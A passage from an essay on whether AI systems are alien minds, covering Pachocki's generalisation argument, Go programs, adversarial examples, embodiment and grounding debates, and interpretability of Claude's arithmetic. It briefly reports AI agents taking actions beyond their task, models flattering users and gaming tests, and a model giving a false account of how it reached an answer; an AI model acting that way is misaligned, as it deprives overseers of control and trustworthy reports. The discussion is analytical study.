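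In a later post, *The space of minds*, Karpathy compares the pressures that shaped animals and language models. Animals had to stay alive in a dangerous world full of rivals, so they have strong drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction. Language models were first trained to imitate text. Then reinforcement learning rewarded them for working out what a task required, and companies selected versions that users liked and came back to. On this account, a language model's typical faults should be flattery and gaming its tests rather than ambition or fear.

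The account also explains why the models' abilities are so uneven. An animal's abilities stay fairly broad because it dies if it fails at any of several essential tasks, but there is no comparable penalty when a language model miscounts the letters in a word.

Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but a muddled one, because the models have absorbed so much human writing. This weakens the prediction about fear and ambition. A system trained on the writing of frightened and ambitious people can produce behaviour that looks like theirs, such as Gemini's despair over the compiler. Karpathy thinks further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as planes are from birds. In an interview that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he says he thinks people should try to make the models a bit more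 animal-like.

Shanahan, who had earlier described chatbots as playing roles, calls language models "exotic mind-like entities". One reason to think them exotic is that the usual ways of counting minds don't work on them. You can return to the middle of a conversation with a chatbot and take it in another direction, while the same network carries on thousands of other conversations. If you ask whether "it" remembers a promise, it is unclear whether you mean the network, the character or that one branch of the conversation. Everyday words for mental states developed among creatures with one body and one past each. Shanahan's phrase lets us use such words with care, without deciding that the system is a person or that nothing is there at all. AISB (2026), a British society for research on AI, warns in a synopsis for a talk on minds that if we think only about human minds, we may see too much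 humanity in AI and may also describe our own thinking as if it were merely an algorithm.

### Pachocki's argument from a different origin

Jakub Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* on September 6, 2026. The title suggests a claim about what AI is like, but Pachocki argues mainly about what we are entitled to assume. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Developers make AI systems by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. They can explain some of the small mechanisms that result, but not the behaviour of the whole.
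2. Human intelligence came from a fundamentally different process.
3. So we can't assume that an AI follows human principles by default, or that it extends the principles it has learned to new cases in the way a person would.
4. As AI systems become smarter, they work with more abstract ideas and in places less and less like those they trained in.
5. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how they will extend what they have learned.

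So good behaviour in training isn't enough to show that an AI will behave well elsewhere. Pachocki concludes that nobody knows well enough what values AI systems will act on, not that their values are bad. He distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to mislead it. He is mostly worried about value alignment.

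The third step is the important one. A simple calculation shows why examples of good behaviour may not be enough. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user gave permission and whether anyone is watching, fully describe any situation. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations. If training teaches a model whether to act in 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ complete rules, about 17 million, still agree with everything it learned but differ in the remaining 24. You could guess how a person taught from the same examples would handle those 24, because you would handle them in much the same way. That reason for confidence doesn't apply to a machine with a different origin.

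Pachocki describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. A person who understood why manipulating people was off limits would probably have seen that the other actions were too.

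He finds weaknesses in both of the usual ways of training values. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, which works well on average but depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. They can also draw on the good characters in the pretraining text, as the persona selection model suggests. He thinks the second method may fail under heavy training on very hard objectives, because a model can learn to adapt its decent-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

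Still, different origins sometimes lead to the same result. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens and a retina, although their last common ancestor had no such eyes. So the argument gives us a reason to check how a system extends its values, but not to expect it to extend them badly.

### Learning without human examples

An AI system may be alien in its origin, its strengths and weaknesses, its goals, or the concepts it uses. Pachocki has good evidence that AI is alien in origin, but he needs a further argument to show that its goals are alien too. Game-playing programs that learned without human examples show most clearly how such an origin affects a mind, if "mind" is the right word.

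In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned from human games. The next year DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. Its developers also trained a similar network on human games. The self-taught network was worse than that one at predicting human experts' moves but played better.

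AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of corner moves that people had worked out over centuries, and later favored others. But it learned about "ladders", a simple zigzag chase that human beginners learn in one of their first lessons, only late in its training. So a learner with no human examples can arrive at some of the same knowledge as people, because that knowledge helps win the game, and still learn it in an order that no person would.

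AI can also have gaps that no person would. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned by playing itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though human amateurs could easily beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo didn't recognize was in danger. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A human champion who lost this way once would surely work out what had gone wrong before the next game.

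These programs are limited evidence about language models. Karpathy points out that Go is a simple, closed world, and he doubts that the same method could work in the messiness of ordinary life. Nobody has made a language model from scratch by having it play against itself. But the programs do show that great ability doesn't require human examples, so as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training, the abilities it adds may not be human ones.

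### Pictures that people and machines see differently

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people took and labelled, yet they can make mistakes that people never do. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a classifier identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they made a change too small to see, the classifier identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples.

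The method is like training in reverse. Instead of adjusting the weights to make the right answer more likely, an attacker adjusts the picture to make a wrong answer more likely. Tiny changes are enough because a picture contains so many numbers. Take a photograph made of 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a very simple classifier that multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If you change every value by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.04. If you pick the direction of each change to suit its weight, they all add up:

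$$150{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 15$$

People can't tell the second picture from the first, but it moves the total nearly 400 times as far. Real classifiers are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the attack to work.

Goodfellow's explanation doesn't settle whether the classifier is responding to noise or to something real. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019, in experiments that Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, using small photographs in ten categories. They altered each photograph invisibly until a classifier put it in a randomly chosen wrong category, and then labelled it with that category. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with cats labelled as ships and frogs as lorries. The researchers trained a new classifier only on these photographs and then tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63% right, whereas it should have got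 about 10% if the invisible changes had been mere noise.

They also ran a harsher version in which every photograph of one category received the same wrong label, so that all the cats might be labelled as deer. A classifier that learned from what people see would have called cats deer in the test and scored close to zero. The new classifier still got 44% right, compared with about 95% after normal training. The invisible patterns must carry real information about what is in a photograph.

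This is good evidence of alien perception, but the difference may be one of degree. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither picture looked like a cat, but people were more likely than chance would predict to choose the one altered to make a classifier label it a cat. The effect on people was small, while the classifiers were completely fooled. Defenders of the alien-mind view would have a stronger case if they claimed that people and classifiers weigh the same clues differently, rather than that their vision has nothing in common.

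### Strengths and weaknesses in unusual combinations

An ability profile can be alien even if every ability in it is within the human range. Suppose scores on two tests follow the usual bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 among people, which is plausible for mental tests. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first test should score about one above average on the second. Fewer than one in 3,000 such people would score two or more below average on the second. A machine with those two scores would be odd because of the combination, even though neither score is odd on its own. Because human abilities are correlated, an employer who sees a person do a difficult job well can usually trust them with an easy one. The same guess is very unreliable with a machine, because its abilities can combine in ways that are rare in people.

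Models no longer make many of their famous mistakes, such as miscounting letters, but they still fail at some tasks much easier than others they can do. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported that models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that the best model read analog clocks correctly only about half the time. Most models also got the car wash question wrong in February, though it is easier than almost any olympiad problem. Newer models may well do better on both, since developers tend to fix well-known weaknesses.

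Other weaknesses show up in long projects and look harder to fix with a few more examples. In September 2026, Fortune reports, OpenAI said that high-level research planning made up only a minimal share of the work its researchers handed to agents. People still set the priorities and judged which results were worth following up. Pachocki, like Karpathy, thinks that training improves easily measured abilities fastest, which would help explain this. Researchers may also prefer to do the planning themselves, so the small share doesn't prove that agents can't do it.

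Test scores may hide some of the unevenness in AI abilities. A passage reproduced by hsu.cy (2025) describes how teams at AI companies build practice problems similar to those in public tests, so that a model becomes strong on just those kinds of problems. Its scores can then look consistent while its abilities remain uneven on problems the tests don't cover.

People are uneven too. We recognise a friend's walk from across a street but can't hold a dozen digits in our heads, and our abilities would probably look jagged if a machine's were the standard. But we're used to our own gaps, which makes people easier for us to predict. Pachocki notes that an AI can still be very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

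### Minds that learned from human culture

The most serious objection to calling language models alien is that they learned from us. A language model is trained on more novels than any person has read, along with many other kinds of human writing, and it seems to have picked up human concepts and prejudices in the process. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues studied a much simpler program that only learned which words tend to appear near which others on the web. It associated flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as people do in psychological tests. It also reproduced the racial and gender biases that those tests find in people, and it learned all of these associations from the text alone. If such a simple program can absorb human attitudes from text, a large language model probably does too.

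This seems right about concepts, and it is a problem for Yudkowsky's map. He compared humans with minds in general, but developers pick a mind that is good at continuing human text rather than a random one from the map. That requirement must rule out a vast number of the stranger minds.

Defenders of the alien-mind view can reply that knowing human values isn't the same as having them. A historian can explain what a medieval monk would have thought sinful without abstaining from any of it. The orthogonality thesis implies that a system could understand perfectly what people care about and still pursue something else. Language models' use of human concepts is therefore stronger evidence that they can understand an instruction to be kind than that they will follow it.

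They can also point out that human text is only the starting point of training. Karpathy thinks people influence every stage, but the later stages reward results, and a system can earn rewards by doing things a person wouldn't. Image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled, yet they picked up patterns that people can't see. Learning from human material may make a system behave like us on most ordinary inputs without making it work like us internally.

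The strength of these replies depends on the system. For an assistant with light post-training, "alien" seems to describe its concepts poorly but its pattern of strengths and weaknesses fairly well. The objection from human culture becomes less reassuring the more a developer trains a system on results alone.

### Whether "grown" hides who decided

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI scare us", 2026) objects that this phrase makes engineers sound like gardeners, who water the plants but aren't to blame for the weather. It argues that people write the formula that scores the model during training, filter the data, choose the optimisation algorithm, approve the budget, and decide when to stop training and when to release the result. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI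 avverte*, an Italian commentary on Pachocki's essay, similarly complains that if progress seems to follow naturally from more computing power, people forget to ask who chose to speed it up and who is paying for it.

The criticism of the word is fair, because Pachocki's own essay describes many deliberate decisions. OpenAI oriented its research around a few methods that improve with more computing power, and he says it could make its models better at mathematics but gives priority to automating AI research. But people can be responsible for something they don't understand. Dog breeders choose which dogs mate, and we hold them responsible for a vicious breed, though none of them designed a dog's brain. Similarly, a developer can choose every setting of a training run and still be surprised by the result, which Pachocki says sometimes happens at OpenAI.

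The Chinese critic mainly argues that something can be unexplained without being uncontrollable. Nobody can trace all the causes of a financial crisis, but nobody concludes that markets have escaped human control and that stock exchanges should close. However, the comparison supports Pachocki more than the critic. Exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall too fast, because nobody can predict what will happen next. Pachocki similarly asks for safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues.

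The critic also accuses Pachocki of treating a gap in current science as a permanent limit on knowledge, and uses Kant to argue that we must in principle be able to understand anything that acts on our world. But Pachocki writes only that a satisfactory theory seems unlikely soon, at least without the help of more powerful AI. The critic objects more convincingly that relying on such AI would mean using a system people don't understand to help them understand such systems.

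The critic retells a story from the *Liezi*, an ancient Chinese book, to show that fear of runaway creations is a Western habit. A craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu with a puppet that sings and dances, and the king is furious when it winks at his concubines. Yan Shi takes it apart and shows him that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. The critic recommends taking AI apart in the same way. Developers can already read every one of a language model's weights, but so far this has explained only parts of what the model does.

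## Whether intelligence needs a body

Yan Shi's puppet was a body without a mind. If a language model has a mind, it has one without a body, and many philosophers and scientists have thought that impossible. They have meant at least three different things by it:

- A body is necessary to acquire intelligence, though someone who already had it might lose the body and go on thinking.
- A body is necessary to have intelligence at all.
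- A body is necessary to have the human kind of intelligence. A machine without one could be intelligent, but it would notice different things and apply its knowledge differently.

An intelligent system that had never had a body would refute the claims that a system needs a body to acquire intelligence or to have it, but it might still be quite unlike a human. People also mean different things by "body". Some mean limbs, some only senses, and some only a way to act and observe the results. Consciousness is a separate question. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that it probably requires life, but a system could use information to achieve goals without being conscious.

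### Skilled drivers and the problem of similarity

In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, draws on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that skill isn't a matter of applying rules. A learner driver follows a rule, such as changing to second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver starts to go by the sound of the engine, which is hard to describe. An expert who comes off a motorway too fast just slows down, without calculating anything. On this account, experience changes how the road looks to the driver and what it seems to call for, and the driver needs no mental picture of the goal. Similarly, people in a gallery step back from a painting until they can see it well, though they couldn't say what distance they were aiming for.

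Webber (2002) replies in *Doing without representation* that such cases show only that skilled action doesn't need a conceptual representation. A tennis player's brain might still represent where the racket should go, in a form the player couldn't put into words.

Even if Dreyfus is right about skill, that doesn't rule out skilled machines. He thinks neural networks learn in a somewhat similar way, because they adjust their connections and don't look up stored examples. His case for a body comes from a further problem, which is that any two things are alike in countless ways:

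1. To learn human skills, a learner has to treat the same situations as alike that people do.
2. Examples don't settle which new situations are alike, because countless ways of grouping them fit the examples.
3. People arrive at the same groupings because they have similar brains, because their bodies lead them to meet the same things early and often (such as objects within reach), and because similar outcomes satisfy them.
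4. A network without a body has little of this in common with people.
5. So it is very unlikely to learn to get around in the human world.

Dreyfus concluded that creatures without bodies would look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

Dreyfus was right that examples alone don't settle how to extend them, and Pachocki has the same worry about AI values. Image classifiers partly support Dreyfus, since they can tell cats from ships by patterns that no person sees. But he didn't consider that language models could learn human groupings from people's writing. That writing already puts stools with chairs and kerbs with steps, so a network trained on it learns a good deal about what people find similar. It won't learn everything this way, because people seldom write down what seems obvious, which may be why so many models recommended walking to the car wash.

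### Robots before reasoning

Eleven years before Dreyfus, the roboticist Rodney Brooks used the same title for a paper about building robots. A later history of that paper, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint about "a retreat into specialized subproblems" among AI researchers. Brooks reasoned that whatever took evolution longest is probably hardest. Life is about 3.5 billion years old, vertebrates about 500 million and writing about 5,000. He inferred that seeing and moving must be the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning should be fairly simple to add. He concluded that researchers should instead begin with complete robots, however simple, that deal with the real world.

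His robots had no central map or plan. One layer of control steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. It didn't need a detailed description of the room, since it could always look again.

The history of AI supports this argument's claim that perception and movement are hard, but not its claim that they must come first. Logic Theorist proved theorems in 1956, decades before any robot could load a dishwasher. How long an ability took to evolve is also an uncertain guide to its difficulty, because most animals had little use for abstract reasoning.

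*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that researchers can study complete agents in real environments without building robots. Operating systems and databases are real environments, and experiments in them are cheaper. An agent that deletes the wrong file has changed something in the world and can find out what it did. So even if Brooks's argument works, it supports a need for action and feedback more than a need for a physical body.

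### Words that lead only to other words

Someone who knows no Chinese and looks up a word in a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary will find only more characters to look up. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a machine could mean anything apart from what people read into them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) sets out his argument that a symbol connected only to other symbols has no meaning of its own. The AI programs Harnad had in mind contained only symbols, so by this reasoning their output meant something only to the people who read it.

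Harnad thought the problem could be solved if some symbols were connected to the senses, through representations of how things look and of the features that separate one category from another. The rest could then get their meaning from definitions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes", and pick one out the first time they see one. Only a small share of words may need a direct connection to the senses. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues analysed several dictionaries and found that about 1% of the words were enough to define all the others.

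Harnad's *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes direct from indirect grounding. It also distinguishes a Turing test in words alone from a harder one, in which a robot must match what people can do with things as well as what they can say about them. He argues that a text-only model lacks the 1% of words that must be grounded directly, and that its other words depend on these. Harnad thinks grounding requires movement as well as senses, but a stationary camera would satisfy the dictionary argument by itself.

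In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. When critics suggested that a program might understand if it controlled a robot, Searle replied that the robot's camera would only send the man more symbols. If Searle is right, putting a chatbot in control of a robot wouldn't make it understand. The best-known objection is that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, much as Herbert Simon's children helped to prove theorems they didn't understand.

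### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied Harnad's problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate with it, and understanding as working out that intent from the expression. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a physical window opened. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn what they mean.

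In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but "Cool idea, great job!" is a believable reply. Then a bear chases the islander, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here. When they gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a similar question, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

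The story implies that a system trained only on text will reveal its lack of understanding when the conversation turns to unfamiliar objects. This prediction has held up badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have something new to say, but a system that generalises doesn't need to memorise them.

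Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments helps explain why models learn more from text than the two expected. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without any record of what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. They admit that this would be unfair, and say that is their point. But colleagues told them that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Ordinary writing is full of similar records, such as complaints that a knot slipped or that a cake sank when someone opened the oven. A model trained on the web therefore has much more to learn from than an octopus listening to two islanders.

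Their definition of meaning is harder to test. If meaning is a link to something outside language, a model might give excellent advice about coconuts without knowing what "coconut" means. Neither the octopus nor a text-only model could recognise a coconut. This is a real gap in ability, although it matters little to someone who only needs written instructions for building a catapult.

Bender and Koller also draw on research into how children learn. In one experiment, babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence that babies need another person with them to learn a language, but weaker evidence about an AI system trained on text that would take a person thousands of years to read.

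### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers the argument that language models don't genuinely think because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He questions whether they lack senses, since text is a kind of input, but he mainly attacks the premise that thought requires them. That premise implies that a thinker that has never been able to sense anything is impossible, so one possible example would refute it.

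The classic candidate for a thinker without senses is the floating man of Avicenna, an eleventh-century Persian philosopher. A man comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart so they don't touch. Avicenna thought the man would know that he existed but know nothing of his limbs or of anything outside him. Chalmers grants that the example is imperfect, because the man has senses and isn't using them. So Chalmers imagines a pure thinker, perhaps an AI, that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might begin with the thought that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

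Nothing about this seems contradictory, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle. One possible obstacle is the theory that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is the theory that thinking consists partly of bodily activity, which Chalmers thinks the evidence supports for some thinking but not all. Scientists might still discover that all human thought shares a mechanism that depends on sensing. Some people would then say that the AI wasn't thinking but doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the difference would matter much.

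A pure thinker would have a rather limited mind. It could think about logic, about itself, and about whatever might be causing its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp redness or dancing, and it arguably couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to him. Being able to read and write would help it a lot, though it still wouldn't fully understand "red". It could then think about Obama through sentences that people wrote because of things he did, which is how most of us think about Julius Caesar.

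Being able to imagine a pure thinker is little evidence that anyone could build one, and Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. He also considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses would never develop the ability to think. He therefore argues against the claim that a thinker must have senses, but leaves open how a mind without them could develop.

### How text could connect a model to things

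Coelho Mollo and Millière propose how a text-only model could be connected to the world. They first reject part of Harnad's solution, because connecting the word "football" to memories of kicking one only links two things inside the same head. It doesn't explain what makes those memories about footballs.

On their own account, a state inside a system represents something in the world when it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training has kept the state because the information was useful. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't have them for that reason, so they don't represent its age. A language model's internal states can carry information about the world because what people write depends on what they see and do. Developers also train models to answer accurately, so if a state that tracks which city is the capital of Australia leads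 to right answers, training strengthens it because of what it tracks.

In a 2026 blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the two philosophers repeat their conclusion that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. Connecting a language model to a separate system that moves a robot's arms doesn't change what the model's internal states are about. One reader objected that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, though the thermometer doesn't understand temperature. This objection misses the philosophers' claim that a model's states can represent things whether or not the model understands them.

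Cojocariu (2026) disagrees more deeply in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, arguing that organisms achieve grounding through encounters with a world that matters to them. A language model can't go hungry, so presumably nothing matters to it in this way. But if grounding depends this much on being alive, we can't infer from its absence whether a system can answer questions about the world correctly.

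### Colours and animals learned from words

Experiments can show how much text conveys about the sensory world. To most people, red looks more like orange than like blue. If a text-only model also represents "red" as closer to "orange" than to "blue", and the same goes for many other colours, the model has recovered some of the structure of colour vision. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the distances between models' representations of colours with a standard map of how colours look to people. They found a significant match, which was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

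In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, or words for directions with positions in a grid of typed symbols. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply some words that weren't in the examples. Given examples of "left", for instance, it could work out "right". The smaller models struggled. GPT-3 seems to have already learned how the words relate to one another, so it needed only a few examples to connect them to colour codes or grid positions. This is close to what Harnad asked for, except that the examples were also text.

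People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour without seeing it. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 of them, and 55 sighted people, about the appearance of animals. The groups mostly agreed on size, height, shape and skin texture, but not on colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest to describe, so the blind participants should have done best on it if they had been repeating descriptions. They seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is, for example that a bat has the skin of a mammal although it is shaped like a bird.

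In a second study from 2021, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas to match in colour more often than two cars would, and gave similar reasons. So people can develop a good theory of colour without seeing any. Blind people still have touch, hearing and a body that moves, so these studies can't show that language alone would have been enough.

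### Smell, touch and movement

Language models allow a cleaner test, since some have been trained only on text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 words: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some questions weren't about any particular sense, such as how exciting a flower is. Others were about how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through movements of the torso. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other.

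| What the questions were about | Comparisons (one model on one feature) | Model not measurably worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Features not tied to a sense or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movements | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six successes on senses and movements. Unlike GPT-3.5 and PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, so Xu and colleagues checked whether the images had helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

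Images can't be the whole explanation, however. GPT-4 also caught up with people on taste, where images should help little. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Gemini had images too, but it fell short on every sense. GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 in many ways, which probably helped.

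Xu and colleagues give two possible explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about what their torso is doing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Developers could fix the first problem with more descriptions of movement, and perhaps with video, but for the second a model would need a body of some kind that it could move. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the models in it are now several generations old.

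### Models with cameras, computers and robots

Many models now take in images, and some control computers or robots. If senses were essential to thinking, you would expect a model to think much better after gaining one. Chalmers notes that the versions of GPT-4 with and without vision got similar scores on standardised tests such as law school exams. Pictures seem to teach a model how things look without making it much better at reasoning in words. Models that take in pictures also don't necessarily see as people do, since they have trouble with analog clocks.

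Agents that operate computers have a better claim to meet Brooks's demand for contact with the real world. When a coding agent makes a mistake, it can detect the consequences. It has no body in the ordinary sense, but unlike the octopus, it isn't listening in on somebody else's conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that in such systems it is unclear whether the language model represents the world or the whole loop of model, memory and tools does.

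They find the newest robots more interesting than a chatbot that has been given robot arms. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series learn from images, language, recorded movements and data on the robot's own position. Training strengthens internal states that help the robot succeed at physical tasks, so some of these states may represent the world much as an animal's do.

These robots also reverse the order that Brooks recommended. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The developers started with a model already trained on language and images, then trained it to control robots. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6% of the examples in the first phase came from elsewhere, including other types of robot and the web.

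### What a body is still needed for

The claim that nothing can be intelligent without a body is now very hard to defend. Language models have helped people solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and AI agents complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. Counting only practical coping with physical surroundings as intelligence would exclude most of what people do in offices and exams.

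The claim that a body is necessary to acquire intelligence also fails as it stands. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go without a body or human examples, and language models acquired much broader abilities from text. However, people with bodies wrote that text. Nobody has built a broadly capable system that didn't learn from creatures with bodies, so it remains possible that a system can acquire broad abilities only if it has a body or learns from creatures that do.

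The claim that a human kind of intelligence needs a body is better supported. Merleau-Ponty remarked that mountains are tall for us, and that our physical abilities determine where we can cross them. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, an essay on his work, takes this to mean that the shape of the body affects what we see. Language models can learn from text which passes people can cross, but not everything about bodies gets into text. In Xu's results, the models were least like people on movement. Blind people's knowledge of appearance shows that no single sense is essential to a human mind, so the claim has to be about having a roughly human body, whatever its senses. A robot body therefore won't automatically make an AI more human, since a kerb that most people step over without noticing may stop a robot on wheels.

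## Whether AI systems reach their answers as people do

Image classifiers can give a photograph the same label a person would but reach it differently, and the same may be true of a language model's answers. *LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) argues that people can err by inferring from a chatbot's fluent language that it thinks like a person, or that people think as chatbots do, by completing patterns. Similar language does not establish that the processes are similar. To compare them, researchers have to look inside the model and know what would count as finding the same process there.

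### Three levels of comparison

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining any system that processes information. The task is what the system works out and why. The procedure is the steps it takes and how it represents information along the way. The machinery is what physically carries out those steps.

Marr's example was a cash register, whose task is addition. A child who adds columns of digits from right to left, carrying where necessary, may follow the same procedure, although the child uses a brain and a pencil and the cash register uses wires. Someone who adds XXXVI and LIX does the same task by a different procedure, because Roman numerals have no columns.

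Nobody claims that a language model has the same machinery as a brain, so the dispute is mostly about whether it follows the same procedure as a person. But the model's task can also differ from what people assume. For example, people who gave GPT-4 a cipher wanted it to decode the message, but it had been trained to predict text.

The similarity between two procedures also depends on how much detail you include. Two people who drive from Paris to Rome through Turin take the same route on a map of Europe, but perhaps not on a street map of Turin.

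### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at particular answers. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept. For each prompt, they mapped which features influenced which others, then checked the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

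Given 36 + 59, the model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for sums that end in 5, much as a child remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer.

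The estimate can therefore be rough, as long as it is within 5 of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would give an answer of 85 instead. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so even a wrong answer might not show which procedure produced it.

| | Child using columns | Pocket calculator | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find the sum | Find the sum | Predict the next token, which here is the sum |
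| Procedure | Add digits from right to left and carry | Much the same, with the digits in binary code | Estimate the size and find the last digit in parallel |
| Machinery | Brain, pencil and paper | Electronic circuits | A neural network running on computer chips |

The calculator's procedure is closer to the child's than Claude's is, though nobody thinks a calculator has a human-like mind. So similarity in one procedure is weak evidence about minds in general. The table also simplifies how people add. Psychologists have found that people reject a wildly wrong sum faster than a nearly right one, which suggests that they too estimate the size of an answer while working it out.

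When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also traced how it produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features active as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions.

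Schools don't teach the model's procedure, which gives the alien-mind view some support. The human-character view would predict the false explanation, because a person would probably give the same one. The pattern-finding view could also account for the explanation, as a stock reply. But if that view means that the model merely recalls sums from its training text, it doesn't easily explain why the feature for 6 and 9 was also active elsewhere.

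One was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement that began at minute 6 would end. Earlier measurements had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers swapped in a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same component for addition in very different kinds of text, including text that doesn't look like a sum.

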